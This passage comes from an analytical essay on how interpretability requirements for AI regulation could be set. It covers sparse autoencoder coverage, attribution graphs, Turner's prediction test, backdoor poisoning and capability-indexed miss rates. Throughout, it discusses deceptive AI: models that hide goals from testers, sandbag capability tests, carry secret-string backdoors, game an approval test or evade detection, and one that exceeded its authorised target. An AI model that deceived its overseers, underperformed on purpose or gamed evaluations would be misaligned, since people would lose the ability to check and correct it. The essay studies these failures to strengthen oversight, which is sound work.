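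The cut-off, where a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature, was consistently at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live features, so its cut-off was roughly one occurrence in 12 million pieces of text. If this pattern holds, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion pieces would take about a billion live features. A model could still learn such a concept, since it would appear ten thousand times in ten trillion pieces of training text.

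The researchers speculate that the pattern is related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is 1/n times as common as the most common one. If a model has a billion concepts that follow this law exactly, an autoencoder with features for the 12 million most common covers 1.2 per cent of the concepts but 79 per cent of their occurrences. If a larger model has ten billion concepts, an autoencoder of the same size covers only 0.12 per cent of the concepts but still 72 per cent of their occurrences.

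A coverage measure averaged over ordinary text could look fairly stable while billions of rare concepts were not covered, possibly including the trigger for a dangerous mechanism.

An autoencoder can represent a concept without having a feature for it. For example, one with no feature for New York City could still represent it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Counting features can also exaggerate progress. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Some of the growth from 1 million to 34 million features therefore came from dividing up concepts that the smaller autoencoders had already captured.

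It is also unclear whether a concept's rarity in Claude's training data is what matters. The researchers trained the autoencoders on text very similar to Claude's training data, so they could not tell whether the difficulty came from Claude or from the autoencoder. If it came from the autoencoder, a developer worried about biological weapons might find more of the relevant features by training one on text about biology, but this would help only with dangers the developer had already thought of.

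All these results come from a single model. Larger models probably have more rare features, since they usually train on more text and retain more obscure facts, but Templeton and colleagues did not test this. Some of the difficulty also came from their training method. About 65 per cent of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. OpenAI later kept the figure to 7 per cent in an autoencoder with 16 million features by initialising it differently and adding a training term that reactivates dead features.

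### More interaction between features

Even a complete list of features would not explain how they produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead of a single-layer sparse autoencoder. The transcoder is a network that stands in for much of the computation in every layer, and theirs had 30 million features in total.

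For a given prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features and the connections are their effects on one another. Special error nodes, which nobody can interpret, hold the difference between the substitute's activity and the real model's. The method also copies the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, but doesn't explain them. Researchers cut the graph down to its most important parts, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation on the real model. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

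The graphs gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate, and "satisfying" was their own judgement. They say that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the rhyming poems they studied. For the rest, they could not tell whether Haiku had not planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

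An inspection that finds nothing therefore provides little reassurance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous mechanism lies behind a particular answer, and that a graph would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. If the graph reveals nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that if their methods found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

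We can infer little about scaling from the success rate, because the study did not apply the same standard to a series of models. The team's most consistent finding was that even simple answers depend on a very large network of causes. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion possible pairs, and ten times as many features would form a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs never interact, so these counts are only an upper limit. The study did not measure how the actual number of interactions grows.

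Haiku used features that work across several languages more than a smaller, less capable model did, which suggests that larger models could be easier to understand in some respects. If a model handles an idea in English and French with the same features, an inspector has to learn one mechanism instead of two. This fits Olah's expectation that concepts become crisper as models approach human level, though it is only one finding about one kind of concept.

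#### Reading a smaller part of the model

Lindsey and colleagues regarded their method as an interim step and expected to publish significantly different ones. In July 2026, Anthropic described one of these, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens starts from the words a model could output. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in activity would affect the model's present and later output, averaged over a thousand prompts. The resulting table of numbers converts the layer's activity into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output.

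The lens doesn't require training a dictionary of millions of features, which is what made larger autoencoders so expensive. It has also found warning signs in models with known flaws. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

The lens can read only a small part of the model's activity, which the researchers call the J-space. Most of the model's features lie outside it. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked Claude from using the J-space, it could still talk normally but lost its higher-order abilities. The J-space therefore seems to matter for deliberate reasoning, and much less for grammar or recalling simple facts.

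By a count of features, the Jacobian lens would score very badly on coverage. But if a model needs deliberate reasoning to carry out a dangerous plan, reading this small part could be worth more than labelling millions of features elsewhere. A harmful habit that runs automatically might escape it altogether. The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which may be a word or part of one, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It does not trace a computation from step to step as an attribution graph does, so it replaces the older method for some purposes only. (Natural language autoencoders likewise avoid labelling a dictionary one feature at a time, but their descriptions can contain false claims.)

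### Labels written by AI

If developers use large dictionaries, someone has to work out what each feature represents. A person who spent one minute on each of 12 million live features would need 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work. AI models can do this much faster. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use those explanations to predict when each would activate. The predictions were considerably better for the features than for the neurons.

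Assuming an AI label costs one cent, labelling 12 million features would cost $120,000 and labelling a billion would cost $10 million, which a large developer could afford. Checking the labels would take much more work. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly a thousand activations for each of a few chosen features to judge how well the labels fitted. Doing the same for a billion features would take about a trillion ratings.

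Without such checks, the labels can mislead. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. According to the post, most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature isn't about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that weak activations are less specific and often involve related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. They also argued that strong activations influence behaviour the most. That is a reasonable defence of the name, but an inspector who searches for a dangerous concept by its label would still get many irrelevant results.

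A label can also have the opposite problem and be too broad, as "stop" was for the "don't stop" feature. Gao and colleagues found that this error becomes more severe as autoencoders grow and their features become rarer and more specific. Catching it means checking text where the label fits but the feature stays inactive, which they considered extremely expensive to do with GPT-4. They instead used a cheaper program that describes a feature as a set of short word patterns. Of the activations the program predicted, 97 per cent were correct for one feature but only 6 per cent for another.

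Automation therefore makes each label cheaper, but larger models need more labels, and each one is harder to check. The total cost will fall only if the price of AI work falls faster than the number of labels and the difficulty of checking them rise. None of these studies measured whether it does. Better AI models should also write better labels, which would help interpretability keep up, but developers would then rely on one model they don't fully understand to explain another.

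Automating the study of interactions is at an earlier stage. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to confirm it by experiment. Even at one hour each, a thousand prompts would take half a working year. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that groups the features in a graph by testing how they respond to varied prompts. On two simple circuits about capital cities, it scored 0.53 for replacement, which is roughly the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes through the selected features rather than through unexplained error. Capital cities are a standard example in this research, so the score is little evidence of how the program would handle a long piece of reasoning.

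### Models built to be interpretable

The strongest contrary evidence is Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), which reports that larger models separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly and learn them more reliably. Guide Labs made the measurements itself and has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells models designed to be interpretable.

The design differs from an ordinary language model in three ways. Before training, the company labels the text with a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts. It then inserts a concept module between the main body of the network and the final step that produces words. The module rewrites the network's activity h as a sum:

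h ≈ k + u + ε

Here k is the part made up of concepts from the library, u is the part made up of other concepts that emerge during training, and ε is whatever is left over. The final step is linear, so the score for each possible next word also splits exactly into contributions from k, u and ε. The company trains the network and the module together to predict text, detect the labelled concepts, rebuild the activity, and avoid duplicating information between k and u.

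Guide Labs trained two families of models over a thousandfold range of computing power. It measured how accurately the module detected concepts, how well the module kept k and u separate, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how well the words each concept promotes matched its human label. All four scores improved with computing power in both families. The company also used the smaller models to forecast the scores of its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Three forecasts were close, but Steerling-8B separated k and u better than forecast.

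Detection and separation of concepts improved mainly with the number of parameters, while the match with human labels improved mainly with the amount of training text. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed computing budget who doubles the parameters has to halve the text. The larger model would then tend to separate concepts better but match their human labels less well.

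These results offer little reassurance about ordinary models. Guide Labs attributes them to its training method, and ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping labelled concepts separate, so there is no reason to expect the same trend there. The library also stays the same size as the models grow. A model could get better at recognising the 33,000 chosen concepts while learning millions of others that nobody has labelled. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet has 12 million live features, and 33,000 is less than 0.3 per cent of that number. If the share of a prediction that passes through concepts includes those in u, as Guide Labs's description suggests, that share could also rise without people understanding any more of the model.

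The module also sits just before the output. It can show that a concept contributed to a word, but the main body of the network, which determines which concepts become active, is still a transformer like those in ordinary language models. An inspector could learn that "deception" contributed to an answer and still have to trace millions of interacting numbers to find out why.

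## One fixed threshold for every model

If the threshold is fixed at 90 per cent, inspectors must find 90 per cent of the planted flaws in every model, from a small one that corrects spelling to the most capable in the world.

A fixed threshold is simple, and developers know it before they pay for a training run, so they can plan their interpretability research around it. Developers and regulators also don't have to agree on how capable a model is. Agreeing would be difficult because the same improvement can look like an eightfold gain on one capability test and a 25% gain on another.

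Another advantage of a fixed threshold is that a model could not lower it by hiding its abilities. If the threshold rose with measured capability, a model that deliberately did badly in capability tests would face an easier interpretability requirement. In 2024, Anthropic sketched some safety arguments for future models on the assumption that the developer could not rule out this behavior.

### Predicting a model's next word

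In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed that developers should have to predict a powerful language model's output to get it approved. For each attempt at the test, a government would give them a varied set of new prompts, perhaps a few hundred, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". Without running the model, the developers would write down the probabilities they expected it to give to the possible next tokens, the short pieces of text it produces. Their average error would have to stay within a fixed tolerance.

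People taking the test could get help from other AI systems only if they could pass the same test on those systems. Without this rule, they could train a near-copy of the model and read off its answers.

Turner wanted to measure errors in the logarithm of the probability but did not give a formula. One possibility is:

error = average over prompts of |ln p − ln q|

Here p is the probability the model gives to its most likely next token, and q is the developers' prediction of that probability. If the model gives the token 50 per cent and they predicted 40, the error on that prompt is 0.22. Suppose the tolerance is an average error of 0.1 over 300 prompts, so the errors may add up to 30. Developers who were exactly right on 299 prompts could then be wrong by a factor of e³⁰, about ten trillion, on the last and still pass. For example, they could predict that a token is practically impossible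 when the model chooses it almost every time. Turner suggested giving more weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an agent that acts on its own, which would help if the regulator knew which prompts were important.

Turner's main reason for the test was that developers would probably have to understand a model to predict it so finely. If they could do this for GPT-4, he thought, they might be ready to use GPT-4 to help them understand GPT-5. The test would also put a price on unpredictability, since anything that made a model harder to predict would make approval harder to get. Companies that wanted to sell models would then have a financial reason to study how they work. (He noted one odd side effect, an incentive to give models smaller vocabularies.)

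He also liked that the test didn't depend on a forecast of how long safety research would take. He compared it with a 30-year cap on computing power, where somebody would have to justify the number 30. With a prediction test, development could resume whenever understanding was good enough. A developer couldn't skip the test by claiming that a new model was only a slightly altered version of an approved one, but if the claim was true, the test should be easy to pass.

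Turner argued that a model would still be useful even if developers could work out its output for themselves, because they would painstakingly predict just a few hundred outputs, and only approximately, to get permission to generate millions.

#### A test that almost nothing would pass

Turner knew the test might be too strict. He would have welcomed a long halt to new frontier models, but he wasn't sure anyone could pass the test, even with a deep understanding of a model. He thought that passing it even for solu-2l, a two-layer language model with 6.3 million parameters, would probably take serious effort and a solution to superposition.

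More recent work on far smaller networks suggests that full understanding is still very difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters, which gives the right answer for 95.3 per cent of lists of ten numbers. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons compute, but most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the explanation remains incomplete.

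Unlike Turner's standard, ARC's requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure, without testing the network on examples. Anyone could predict a single output of a 432-parameter network by doing the arithmetic on paper, but that would amount to running it. A regulator who demanded full understanding in ARC's sense would still ban this network, even though it can only pick out the second-largest number.

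Turner suggested starting with a looser tolerance and tightening it over time, which would let some models through at first and give developers notice of the stricter tests to come. But two models reviewed on the same day would still face the same tolerance, however different their capabilities. The regulator would also have to choose a schedule without knowing how fast understanding or capability would advance, which is much the same problem as justifying the number 30. If capability jumped early, a very powerful model would face the loosest version of the test. Turner also considered asking developers to predict only which algorithm a model would write in a programming task, but thought this would be far too easy.

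*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, by Chan, makes a related proposal that uses evaluation results instead of tokens. Developers see some results, then predict whether the model will succeed at each of a new set of tasks. They could pass by doing better than a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Some such comparison is necessary because, if a model succeeds at 95 per cent of the tasks, a person who always answers "yes" will be right 95 per cent of the time without understanding anything. But the pass mark would then depend on the control group's skill, so it would not be strictly fixed. Chan also warns against restricting the predictors so tightly that they would fail even with a well-understood model.

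### Whether ordinary text reveals rare behaviour

A few months before Turner's post, Hubinger argued that people may be able to predict a model's behaviour on testable tasks without the relevant kind of understanding. The best way to prepare for such predictions might be to get very good at predicting text from the web. The important question is whether the model would turn on its developers if it had a good opportunity, and nobody can test this directly.

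He made the argument more precise in a comment under Turner's post. Suppose a superintelligent model has a goal of its own and predicts web text only because that serves the goal. To predict its output on ordinary prompts, the developers can ignore the goal, treat the model as a nearly perfect predictor of web text, and build the best text predictor they can. Improving their predictor raises their score on the test but teaches them nothing about the goal. When the model gets into a situation where it could defeat them, it does something they didn't expect.

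Turner accepted that a predictor could make some progress using the statistics of text, but he thought developers would have to model the network's circuits to get the error below a certain level. He suspected that a model's exact probabilities reveal something about its internal structure even while it is pretending, but was very unsure how much. He also did not think a real model would learn to wait for the factors of RSA-2048. In practice, he expected developers to predict one batch of models before training larger ones, and to make predictions throughout training, so they would not start with a finished superintelligence.

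Hubinger replied that without a strong reason to believe Turner's claim, nobody could call a model safe just because it passed the test. Turner agreed, and on 26 June 2023 he edited the post to say that the test was one tool among several, not a sufficient condition for deployment, and that powerful models should probably be banned indefinitely.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared the predictions of a language model with those of rules based on counting. The model had 160 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. A typical rule looks up the last few words in the training text and counts what came next. Others leave out some of those words or allow any word in their place. The best rule agreed with the model's top choice 79 per cent of the time, and the figure was 68 per cent in a similar experiment on Wikipedia.

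These figures overstate how well text statistics would do in Turner's test. For each passage, Nguyen picked the best of up to 378 rules after seeing the model's output. Developers taking the test would have to choose a rule before seeing the output, and correctly predict the probabilities as well as the top word.

Interpretability has not clearly done better. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model with up to 10 million interpretable features. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so it was harder than Nguyen's and the percentages aren't comparable. The replacement also keeps the original's attention layers, so using it might count as running part of the model.

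Turner may well be right that very accurate predictions would require real understanding. But setting a fixed threshold requires knowing how low an error text statistics alone can achieve, and none of these experiments shows that.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare behaviour by other means in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each prompt in a small test set is to produce an unwanted answer, even if it normally produces a harmless one. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

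This forecasting method is useful for a company about to serve millions of people, but it doesn't answer Hubinger's objection. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution. A model whose behavior changes only when it receives a signal the testers cannot produce would violate this assumption. The method also requires running the model, so a good forecast is little evidence that anyone understands why the model behaves as it does.

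#### Building a model to pass

Announcing a threshold in advance helps honest developers plan, but dishonest developers can use it to cheat. A commenter under Turner's post suggested training a model to be very stupid unless the prompt begins with a secret string. The government's prompts would not contain the string, so the developer could easily predict the stupid answers and pass. The commenter compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less when they detected a test. Another commenter proposed pushing the model towards simple statistics about pairs of words, just enough to bring its output within the tolerance. Turner was concerned about the secret string, but he thought the second trick would damage performance too much.

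Even passing the test honestly would not show that a model is safe, because a developer could correctly predict that its model will do harm. Turner agreed that the test covers only predictability and meant it to be used alongside other tests.

In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the proposal, explaining in one line that he had realised he didn't believe in deceptive alignment, the hypothesis that a model might behave well in training to pursue a different goal later. His reason concerns how likely the danger is, so it doesn't settle whether developers could pass the test or what a pass would show. People have less reason to demand such a strict test if they don't worry about deception, but anyone who does worry about it still needs an answer to Hubinger.

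### A bar set by the smallest backdoor

A coverage requirement of 90 per cent has no obvious connection to any particular danger. A regulator could instead start with a danger and work out how much coverage is needed to detect it.

Anthropic's 2024 safety case sketches contain an example. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The first sketch relies on interpretability. All its evidence is hypothetical, and Anthropic published it to get feedback, not as a policy.

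In the sketch, the developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model and looks for features connected with deception or harmful plans. It monitors these features while people use the model and ends the session if one of the most worrying ones activates. This protection fails if the model can plan something harmful using features that the autoencoders never learned, so the developer has to show that it has found enough of the relevant features.

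Anthropic proposes to do this by studying backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding documents to a model's training data. The developer uses experiments to find the smallest number of documents that can reliably insert a backdoor, and how many times an autoencoder must encounter something to learn a feature for it. The developer then trains the autoencoders on enough of the model's original training text to learn the features involved.

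The sketch gives no formula, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let B be the smallest number of documents that inserts a backdoor, r the number of encounters needed to learn a feature, and f the fraction of the training text that the autoencoders see. On average they encounter f × B of the documents, so the requirement is:

f × B ≥ r, or f ≥ r ÷ B

If B is 500 and r is 100, the autoencoders need at least 20 per cent of the text. If r is 1,000, the whole text is not enough because it contains only 500 of the documents, so the developer would have to show them to the autoencoders more than once.

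Backdoors are the benchmark because Anthropic expects a model to need fewer examples to learn a deliberately designed backdoor than to learn misbehaviour by accident. Autoencoders trained on enough text to detect the smallest backdoor should then detect accidental misbehaviour too. This seems plausible for behaviour that a model learns from its pretraining text. It is less convincing for behaviour learned later, when the developer rewards the model for completing tasks, because the pretraining text may contain no examples of it.

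*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed to insert a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on correspondingly more text. If B and r stay the same, so does f, which means that a developer who trains a model on ten times as much text must also train its autoencoders on ten times as much.

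The autoencoders would probably need more features as well. Suppose a trigger appears 500 times in 10 trillion pieces of text, or once in 20 billion. If rare concepts are as hard to find as they were in Claude 3 Sonnet, an autoencoder would need about 20 billion live features to have an even chance of including one for the trigger. With 100 trillion pieces of text and the same 500 appearances, it would need 200 billion. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest autoencoder had 12 million live features, so this is a very long extrapolation, and more common features might also reveal a backdoor. Still, the same requirement to catch the smallest backdoor becomes harder to meet as training data grows.

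Anthropic says missing features are a hard problem, particularly for backdoors of this kind. The experiments might show that ruling them out takes an unreasonable number of samples or features. The developer would then know the requirement but be unable to meet it. The approach also probably depends on a consistent set of features explaining the model's reasoning well, and Anthropic doesn't know how far this is true. Even with the right features, false alarms could be common. For example, a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan might activate when the model writes about Voldemort.

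There is also no agreed pass mark for the auditing game that the sketch uses as a final test of the whole safety procedure. In the hypothetical results, the inspectors catch every misbehaving model, but Anthropic admits that it isn't clear what should count as passing if the results are less clear-cut. For example, the inspectors might lose a round, improve their methods, and win all the later ones. Test models are difficult to make, so they may not vary much, and the inspectors could become good at catching only the kinds they have practised on.

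Even if the inspectors win ten rounds out of ten, their miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They would need about 300 wins in a row to show that it was below 1 per cent, and the result would apply only to flaws like those in the game. Starting from a specific danger gives a reason for the amount of coverage, but the regulator still has to choose an acceptable miss rate.

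### Why the same percentage means less for a larger model

If a model has N features and researchers have explained a share c of them, the uncovered remainder is:

R = (1 − c) × N

Coverage of 90 per cent leaves 1 million features uncovered in a model with 10 million, and 10 million uncovered in a model with 100 million. Leaving only 1 million uncovered in the larger model would require 99 per cent coverage.

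| Features in the model | Uncovered at 90 per cent coverage | Coverage needed to leave 1 million uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0% |
| 10 million | 1 million | 90% |
| 100 million | 10 million | 99% |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 99.9% |

For the model with 100 million features, going from 90 to 99 per cent means explaining 99 million features instead of 90 million. That is only a tenth more, but the extra 9 million would probably include many of the rarest features, which are the hardest to find. The right-hand column is zero in the first row because a model with 1 million features would meet a limit of 1 million uncovered features even if nobody had studied it. Allowing an unstudied model would be reasonable only if it were too weak to do much harm.

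A dangerous mechanism could be among the uncovered features. Suppose, for illustration, that each uncovered feature independently has a one in ten million chance of being part of such a mechanism. At 90 per cent coverage, the chance that at least one dangerous feature is uncovered is about 10 per cent for the model with 10 million features and 63 per cent for the one with 100 million. Nobody knows the real rate, and it might fall with size if the extra features in larger models mostly represent harmless facts. It would have to fall about tenfold to offset the tenfold increase in uncovered features.

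These counts are only a proxy for how much of a model remains unexplained. Researchers cannot measure the true number of features, and they decide how many to look for. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 300,000 to 30 million features. A developer who had explained 270,000 features could report 90 per cent coverage with the smallest dictionary, but only 0.9 per cent with the largest. A rule based on feature counts would therefore encourage developers to use small dictionaries unless it also fixed their size.

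A fixed threshold can also block models that hardly anyone considers dangerous. One critic asked Turner whether developers could pass his test for an obviously safe model, such as a new version of Meta's small Llama 7B. Turner replied that he also worried about the test being too strict. His proposal was in any case about "powerful" models, but exempting weak ones means somebody has to decide which models are powerful, and this brings back the capability tests that a fixed threshold was meant to avoid. A cut-off based on computing power would be easier to apply, but computing power is only a rough guide to capability.

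Even with an exemption for models below a cut-off, a model just above it would face the same threshold as one that could break into a bank's network without help. If the regulator allows a miss rate of 10 per cent to give the weaker model a realistic chance of passing, inspectors may also miss one flaw in ten in the stronger model, where a single flaw could do far more damage.

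## Thresholds that rise with measured capability

A regulator could accept a rough explanation of a weak model but demand a very good one of a strong model. Hubinger proposed this in March 2023 in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. He wanted to pair a test of understanding with tests of capability, so that developers would have to understand a model better the more it could do. He didn't choose a capability index or say how quickly the requirement should tighten, so anyone who applies his idea has to decide both.

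### Why Hubinger tied understanding to capability

Hubinger argues that a model might deceive the people running behavioural tests, either because it has a hidden goal or because it is predicting what an AI with a hidden goal would do. To catch it, testers have to outwit a highly capable adversary. Developers who try to prevent deception from arising don't necessarily face one, so he thinks it could be easier to find training methods that reliably produce safe models than to check reliably whether a given model is safe.

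He also worries about which tests become standard. A deceptive model could pass an audit in which outsiders observe its behaviour but see neither its internals nor saved copies from its training. If passing such an audit became the accepted standard for safety, developers would have little reason to make sure that their models weren't deceptive.

His alternative is to examine whether the developer's staff can explain what sort of model they got and why they got it. He thinks the public would find this a reasonable demand, because other industries don't normally deploy powerful systems that nobody understands. Behavioural tests would continue, partly because they might catch the first deceptive model, which researchers could then study in detail. The required understanding would increase with capability because more capable models could be better at hiding their deception.

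Hubinger distrusts behavioural tests of whether a model is safe but relies on behavioural tests of what it can do, which seems inconsistent. He responds in a footnote that faking incapability would be much harder for a model than faking good intentions, provided the testers can fine-tune it (train it further on the task in question).

Suppose a model can break into a practice network but deliberately fails. Fine-tuning it to succeed corrects each failure by adjusting its parameters until it stops failing. To keep hiding its ability, the model would have to manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger expects this to be pretty difficult. By contrast, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already gives the answers that training rewards, so training has no error to correct.

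The argument is convincing for tasks whose answers testers can check. It is weaker for tasks such as choosing a promising research direction, because fine-tuning needs a reliable score and nobody has one for these tasks. It also covers only a model that hides its ability. A developer that would rather not discover the ability can skip the fine-tuning.

### From tolerated risk to a miss rate

A regulator could work out how strict the threshold should be from the amount of harm it is willing to risk. Let q be the chance that the model under review has a dangerous flaw, m the miss rate, H the harm if the flaw goes unnoticed, and R the expected harm that the regulator tolerates. The chance that the model has a flaw and inspectors miss it is q × m, so the requirement is:

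q × m × H ≤ R, or m ≤ R ÷ (q × H)

Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, an unnoticed flaw does 100 units of harm, and the regulator tolerates 1 unit per model. The allowed miss rate is then 1 ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 10 per cent. If the potential harm rises tenfold with each level of capability and nothing else changes, the allowed miss rate falls to 1 per cent at the next level and 0.1 per cent at the level after that.

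Inspectors also have to show that they meet the limit. If their true miss rate is m, the chance that they find every flaw in n independent test cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must fall to 5 per cent, which takes about 3 ÷ m cases. If they miss one flaw, they need about 4.7 ÷ m cases.

| Harm from an unnoticed flaw | Allowed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
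|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 1,000 units | 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 10,000 units | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |

Even the first row is demanding by current standards. AuditBench has only 14 different planted behaviours, and four models with the same behaviour are not four independent cases. Inspectors who found all 14 could still have a true miss rate as high as 19 per cent. In practice, the best set of tools failed in 42 per cent of runs.

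#### The assumptions behind the formula

Nobody has measured how quickly harm rises with capability, and the tenfold steps are only an illustration. If harm tripled at each step, the allowed miss rates would be 10, 3.3 and 1.1 per cent. If it rose a hundredfold, they would be 10, 0.1 and 0.001 per cent, and testing for the last rate would take 300,000 cases.

Harm also depends on what the developer lets the model do. A model without internet access can do less damage than the same model with a browser and a company's passwords, so a developer could meet the limit by restricting the model instead of inspecting it better. This seems sensible as long as the restrictions hold, but a more capable model may be better at getting around them.

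The chance of a flaw, q, may also change. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A developer with results like these could argue that q has fallen. If q fell tenfold while H rose tenfold, the allowed miss rate would not change, and the capability-indexed threshold would become a fixed one.

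There is good reason to be cautious about that argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring in its review of the model, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies (METR, 2026). METR added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A regulator who shares this concern would keep q constant until there was evidence beyond the model's behaviour.

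The formula also assumes that inspectors are no more likely to miss severe flaws than mild ones. Suppose nine flaws in ten each do 10 units of harm and the tenth does 910, for an average of 100. Inspectors who find all the mild flaws and none of the severe ones have a miss rate of 10 per cent. Multiplying the miss rate by the average harm gives an expected harm of 10 units per flawed model, but the true figure is 91. A model that hides its most dangerous behaviour most carefully would produce this pattern.

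Finally, R in the example is the risk from one model. If developers release ten models a year at this limit, the yearly risk is ten times as large. A yearly limit on total risk would prevent this, but then each model's threshold would depend on how many others came out that year.

### Steps or a curve

The threshold could tighten in steps, with the same requirement for all models in a tier, or along a continuous curve. A simple curve is:

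m = 10% ÷ hours

Here "hours" is the model's task length at a 50 per cent success rate. The formula assumes, for illustration, that harm is proportional to task length and that 10 per cent is the right miss rate at one hour. The allowed miss rate is 1 per cent at ten hours and reaches 100 per cent at six minutes, so very weak models are exempt without a separate cut-off. The 42 per cent miss rate from AuditBench would be good enough only for a model with a task length of up to about 14 minutes.

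A regulator could instead use tiers, allowing 10 per cent from 1 to 10 hours, 1 per cent from 10 to 100, and 0.1 per cent above that. A developer whose model measures 9.9 hours would need about 30 test cases, but at 10.1 hours it would need about 300. On the curve, the same small improvement raises the number from 297 to 303. Tiers therefore give the developer a strong incentive to stop just below a tier boundary.

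A developer that holds its model at 9.9 hours, just below the 10-hour threshold, until its inspection methods improve is doing roughly what the rule's designers wanted. But it could also keep improving the model and look for a test on which it still scores 9.9. Another problem with tiers is that a developer can take a model from 10 hours to 99 without facing a stricter requirement.

However, tiers need less precise measurements of capability, because the regulator only has to know which tier a model is in. This is easy to determine when the model's capability is near the middle of a tier.

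Placing a model in a capability tier can be very hard near a boundary, as Anthropic's experience with its own tiers shows. One boundary is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report placed its models below that boundary. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

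According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the line had already been crossed. The estimate is almost exactly on the line, and the range extends well to both sides of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can do little to settle whether the line has been crossed.

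### Choosing a capability index

Training compute is the easiest index to apply. A developer knows roughly what it will be before training starts, and a model cannot lower it by performing badly. But compute doesn't reflect improvements in training methods or in the software that surrounds a finished model.

Tests of dangerous capabilities suit the formula better, because they bear directly on H. OpenAI rates its models separately for each kind of danger, using levels called High and Critical. The company's report on its November 2026 models, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, places GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same levels, except that it doesn't reach High for self-improvement. A regulator would therefore have to choose between one threshold based on the worst danger and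 a separate threshold for each.

These tests also cannot measure further improvement once a model gets the maximum score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench benchmark. A threshold based on that benchmark would stop rising just as models became more dangerous.

#### Epoch's index

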